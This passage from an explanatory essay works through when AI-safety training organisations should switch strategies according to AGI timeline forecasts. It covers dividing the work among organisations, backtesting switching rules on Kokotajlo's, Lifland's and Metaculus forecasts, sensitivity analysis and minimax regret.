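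But if all ten organisations close their courses and turn out to be wrong, reopening will be harder than if only one had closed. One organisation could hire teachers from the other nine, but if none of them has taught for years, there may be few teachers left to hire. If this doubled the cost of reopening, none of them should reopen until the probability of short timelines fell below 0.20, instead of 0.30. Organisations that plan to close together should agree beforehand on which of them will keep enough staff and material to start again.

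### Ways to divide the field

One remedy is for organisations to review their strategies at different times. If the ten reviewed theirs in turn over three months, each could see how many had already switched and use the threshold for that share. At a probability of 0.5, and ignoring switching costs, six would switch and the other four would keep teaching. If all ten reviewed on the same day and saw that nobody had switched, each would conclude that short-horizon work was badly neglected, and all ten would switch. However, an organisation that waits three months loses about a sixteenth of the benefit of switching, or nearly 4 points if timelines are short. Staggering reviews also gives organisations more chances to copy each other.

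Organisations could instead agree in advance who will switch at which probability. With logarithmic returns, the ten thresholds should be about 0.03, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.93. At a probability of 0.40, five organisations would be doing short-horizon work. If the probability rose to 0.50, only the organisation with the 0.45 threshold would switch. The lowest thresholds should go to groups that already know AI companies well, and the highest to those whose courses would be hardest to rebuild.

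The agreement would be hard to keep. Staff at the school with a threshold of 0.93 would have to keep teaching even when they thought there was a 90% chance of short timelines. Some would probably leave, even though they could add most by teaching, given what the other nine were doing.

A funder who supports all ten could pay for the division directly, much like the ruler Kitcher imagines assigning scientists to theories. This replaces ten judgements about timelines with one, but an error would do less harm. If the right probability is 0.40 and the funder thinks it is 0.50, one organisation in ten ends up with the wrong strategy. If ten organisations with a common threshold between those figures made the same error, all of them would choose the wrong strategy. However, a large funder might put most of its money behind its own best guess, as an organisation would. Several funders publishing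 their target shares would reduce this risk, and each could fill gaps that the others leave.

Independent forecasts could make the organisations' errors less correlated. Each organisation can write down its probability and reasons before hearing anyone else's, and then they can all publish together. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if its first few members have to choose without seeing each other's choices. If forecasting independently reduced the correlation between the ten organisations' errors from 0.8 to 0.5, the effective number of judgements would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. It could not rise to ten, because all the organisations would still have read METR's report.

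The order of discussion matters too. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the first person to decide has slightly better information than the others, they all follow and the group learns nothing more. It may therefore be better for the least well-informed to go first. At a meeting of the ten organisations, the best-known forecaster should probably speak last.

Better forecasts alone could make organisations' strategies more alike by bringing everyone to the same probability, and would not divide tasks among organisations. Forecasts work best alongside an agreement on who does what, since organisations that agree about timelines can still do different work.

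The training organisation can use some of this without a formal agreement. Suppose its staff put the probability of short timelines at 0.60 and then ask the other nine schools about their plans. If eight have already switched, the threshold for switching is 0.73, so the staff should keep teaching. They should also keep teaching if the eight have only made firm plans to switch, so it is worth asking before those schools close.

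## Testing the rule before relying on it

The training organisation could now use any of four rules: a single threshold of 0.40, a band of 0.30–0.50, a wider band of 0.19–0.66, or gradual reweighting. So far its staff have tried them only on invented readings. They can also work out what they would have done under each rule in the past, using forecasts that someone published at the time:

1. Write down the rule, the payoffs and the costs before looking at any forecasts.
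2. Choose one source and list its forecasts with their dates and definitions.
3. Convert each forecast into the probability that the rule uses.
4. Apply the rule at each date, using only what people knew then.
5. Count the switches, their cost and the time spent on each strategy.
6. Repeat the test with another source.

The first step matters because anyone can find a threshold that would have worked well on a history they have already seen.

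### How published timelines have moved

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the fullest public records of AGI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median date for AGI back to 2018, when it was roughly 2070. It fell to about 2050 in early 2020 and to 2030 by November. He moved it to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in 2022 and kept it there until January 2025. Over the next year he moved it later in steps, to December 2030. In April the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than he expected.

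His colleague Eli Lifland started with a much later median, 2060 in 2021, and had moved it to 2031 by April 2025. Three months later he pushed it back to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model. That correction would have lowered the probability used by an organisation following his forecasts, regardless of how AI systems were progressing.

Larger groups' forecasts have also changed a lot. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that, within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 years away. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, timelines were about 30% shorter in 2023 than in 2022.

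### Eight forecasts, four rules

Kokotajlo's record consists mostly of medians, so the staff need a way to turn a median into a probability of arrival within four years. The simplest is to assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, if it hasn't arrived already. If the median is m years away:

P(within four years) = 1 − 2^(−4/m)

Where he gave only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does. For November 2026, it uses a 50% chance by the end of 2027, the midpoint of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for the whole group. The last column shows the best number of people to assign to short-horizon work, assuming logarithmic returns.

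| Date of forecast | Median | Years away | Probability within four years | Target for gradual reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2029 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 8 people |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.6 | 0.45 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 2027 | 3.4 | 0.56 | 13 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 15 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 11 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | 0.43 | 11 |
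| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 3.2 | 0.58 | 13 |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 19 |

Between December 2022 and January 2025 the probability rose by 22 points although his median never moved. The date was simply getting closer.

Suppose the organisation starts by teaching, except under gradual reweighting, where it starts with 8 people on short-horizon work and closes a quarter of the gap every three months. Over the 58 months to November 2026, the results are:

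| Rule | Full switches | Cost of changes | Months teaching | Months on short-horizon work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, 0.40 | 1 (December 2022) | 10 points | 11 | 47 |
| Band 0.30–0.50 | 1 (February 2024) | 10 points | 25 | 33 |
| Band 0.19–0.66 | 1 (January 2025) | 10 points | 36 | 22 |
| Gradual reweighting | 0 | 0.8 points | 27 (share of staff time) | 31 (share of staff time) |

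The single threshold does better here than on the invented readings, but only just. The constant-chance formula gives 0.43 for January 2026, which is probably too high. Interpolating between the probabilities that Ord read off Kokotajlo's distribution gives about 0.40. If the figure had been 0.39, the organisation would have reopened its courses in January and closed them again in April, losing 30 points in total instead of 10. The wider band's result is just as sensitive to small changes. If the January 2025 figure had been 0.65 instead of 0.67, the organisation would have kept teaching for another 22 months.

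Gradual reweighting avoided these sudden changes, but it left the organisation short of people for short-horizon work in November. It had about 13 when the target jumped to 19, and at its usual pace it would still have only 17 a year later, which is slow when the median estimate is 14 months away.

The choice of forecaster affects the result more than the choice of rule. With Lifland's medians, the same formula gives a probability of 0.09 in July 2022 and at most 0.36 up to April 2026. An organisation that followed him would have taught throughout under any of the three threshold rules. It would then have switched in November 2026, because even the bottom of the group's range implies a probability of about 0.8.

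Metaculus forecasts give a third answer. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, using the stricter of two definitions. In late 2026, the estimate on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030. These dates imply probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.56. Staff who used 0.56 would switch under the single threshold or the narrower band, but keep teaching under the wider band.

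A list of percentiles is a safer starting point than a median alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives percentiles for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. The constant-chance formula then puts his 90th percentile in October 2030, fairly close to the April 2030 he gave. Applied to Lifland's median, the formula gives the end of 2037, but he gave October 2070.

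### What the past forecasts leave open

The test counts switches and their cost, but it can't show which rule did the most good, because that depends on when transformative AI arrives. The first four-year period ended in early 2026 without it. The second ends in December 2026, so the organisation with the single threshold will probably have switched too early by the example's definition. That would be weak evidence against its rule, since an event with a 45% probability is more likely not to happen than to happen. The organisation's safety measures might also prove useful in 2027. The periods that began when the two bands triggered a switch run until 2028 and 2029.

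The eight readings also don't all measure the same thing. Kokotajlo's early statements used several definitions of AGI. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its members were inconsistent about whether to allow for government intervention. So some of the rise to 0.92 could come from the change in the question.

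The test applies payoffs estimated in 2026 to decisions made in 2022, when AI companies had far less capable systems to protect. It also uses only one person's forecasts from one five-year period, and a different run of AI releases could have produced many more reversals.

### Which estimates change the decision?

A *sensitivity analysis* varies the inputs to a decision to see which ones it depends on. Suppose the staff are teaching, put the probability of short timelines at 0.60 and expect the 80/20 signal in a year. Their threshold is 0.66, so they should wait. The table changes one input at a time, keeping the early-switch loss at 40:

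| Input | Original value | Changed to | New threshold | Switch now at 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-switch loss / early-switch loss | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| | | 2 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Switching cost | 10 points | 5 points | 0.62 | No |
| | | 20 points | 0.71 | No |
| Signal's reliability | 80% | 70% | 0.598 | Yes, barely |
| | | 90% | 0.71 | No |

The switching penalty hardly affects the decision, since it would have to fall below 2 points before the staff should switch now. A less reliable signal again favours switching.

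The late-switch loss deserves the most attention. Raising it from 60 to just over 75 points would change the decision, and half of the 60 points comes from the staff's guess that a researcher-year is worth twice as much if timelines are short. Without that doubling, the loss would be 30 points and the threshold would be 0.81. Reasonable people could easily favor either change.

Varying one input at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. The threshold is 0.62 with a late-switch loss of 70 and 0.63 with a signal that is right 75% of the time, so neither change alone justifies switching at 0.60. Both changes together lower the threshold to 0.59, so the staff should switch.

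The probability is even less certain. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median implied 0.58 and Lifland's 0.32, although they work together and had seen much the same evidence. The staff might learn more by finding out why the two disagree than by refining their estimate of the cost of hiring.

### Signs of a bad rule

If a rule would have led the organisation to reverse course repeatedly, its band is probably too narrow or its probabilities are moving too much. Two full switches and two returns lose 40 points, as much as closing the courses when timelines are long.

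The opposite fault is a threshold that no plausible evidence could reach. Staff who start at a probability of 0.20 and refuse to switch below 0.95 need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 76. Three independent 80/20 signals give only 64, so they need four, and at one a year they wouldn't switch until the four years were over. But they shouldn't define "plausible" too narrowly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues later inferred that November speedup from METR's assessment.

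A third sign is that people revise their payoff estimates just after the forecast changes. Suppose the probability reaches 0.55, above the 0.50 threshold set by switching costs, and the teachers then decide that training is worth 130 points on long timelines instead of 100. The early-switch loss becomes 70, the threshold rises to 80 / 130, or about 0.62, and the courses stay open. The new estimate may be right, but the staff should ask whether they would have made the same revision if the probability had fallen. Someone who hasn't seen the latest forecast could check the revision.

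The last fault is harder to spot in a test because it lies in the choice of scenarios. "Within four years" and "later" cover every date, but a single average for "later" can hide an important case. Suppose a third of the long timelines end in five to eight years, where training is worth 60 points and short-horizon work 70. In the rest, training is worth 120 and short-horizon work 55, so the averages are still 100 and 60. If new evidence raises that third to a half, the average for training falls to 90 and the average for short-horizon work rises to 62.5. The threshold based on switching costs alone then falls from 0.50 to 0.43, even though the probability of short timelines has not changed.

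The short column can have a similar problem, since staff probably can't achieve the full 80 points in the 14 months left by Kokotajlo's November median. The table also leaves out a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments arranged one, work on enforcing it might matter more than either strategy in the table.

### Should a good plan depend on timelines at all?

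Some campaigners for a pause in AI development have argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this whole exercise is a distraction. They think the danger is already clear enough to act on, and that an organisation whose plan changes with every timeline update should find a more robust plan. They have seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. People also forget that a project can do good before it is finished. A doctoral student, for example, can organise other students long before graduating.

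Others on the forum replied that timelines affect even robust plans. Timelines help determine which government a campaign has to persuade, how fast donors should spend, and whether a student has time for graduate school. A campaign for a pause has to decide how quickly to use its money and volunteers.

The objection is convincing against following every update, but the thresholds already prevent most of that. Under each band, the organisation would have switched once in nearly five years of Kokotajlo's forecasts. The objection is also right that robust work can remove much of the problem. If the organisation were already running its short courses for engineers, worth 60 points on short timelines and 85 on long ones, and would lose 10 points by leaving them, it should move to short-horizon work only above 0.78. Only the last of the eight readings is that high. The organisation would still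 need a threshold, because at 0.92 it would gain about 6 points by switching, even after subtracting the 10 points lost in the change.

### Limiting the worst regret

Staff who distrust every forecast could use *minimax regret*, which doesn't require probabilities. It means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best option on the timeline that turns out to be true. The largest regret for teaching is the late-switch loss of 60 points, and the largest for short-horizon work is the early-switch loss of 40, so these staff would choose short-horizon work.

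Minimax regret therefore favours short-horizon work, even if the staff are 99% sure that timelines are long. At that probability, training is worth about 99 points and short-horizon work about 60, so choosing short-horizon work loses about 39 points on average. With two strategies and two timelines, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with each timeline at a probability of 0.50. If the organisation already runs training and switching loses 10 points, the worst regret is 50 for both strategies, so the method favours neither.

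The answer can also depend on an option nobody chooses. Suppose the staff could found a university department worth 10 points on short timelines and 150 on long ones. This option raises the best possible result on long timelines, so the worst regret of short-horizon work rises to 90. The worst regret of training stays at 60, and the department's is 70. The staff should now keep training, even though they have rejected the department.

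Expected value assumes that the staff can assign usable probabilities to the timelines and that they care about the average result. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but it gives an unlikely timeline the same influence as a likely one, and its result depends heavily on which options and timelines are listed. Both methods assume that a point is worth the same on short and long timelines.

A compromise is to take a range of credible probabilities and choose the option whose worst *expected* regret within that range is smallest. In April 2026, the two forecasters' medians gave a range from 0.32 to 0.58. Including the switching cost, the worst expected regret was 8 points for continuing to teach (at 0.58) and 18 points for switching (at 0.32), so the staff should have kept teaching. By November, the group's whole range was above 0.75, so anyone who trusted it should have switched. Adding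 Erdil's much lower estimate to the range could reverse that answer, so the staff still have to decide whose forecasts are credible.
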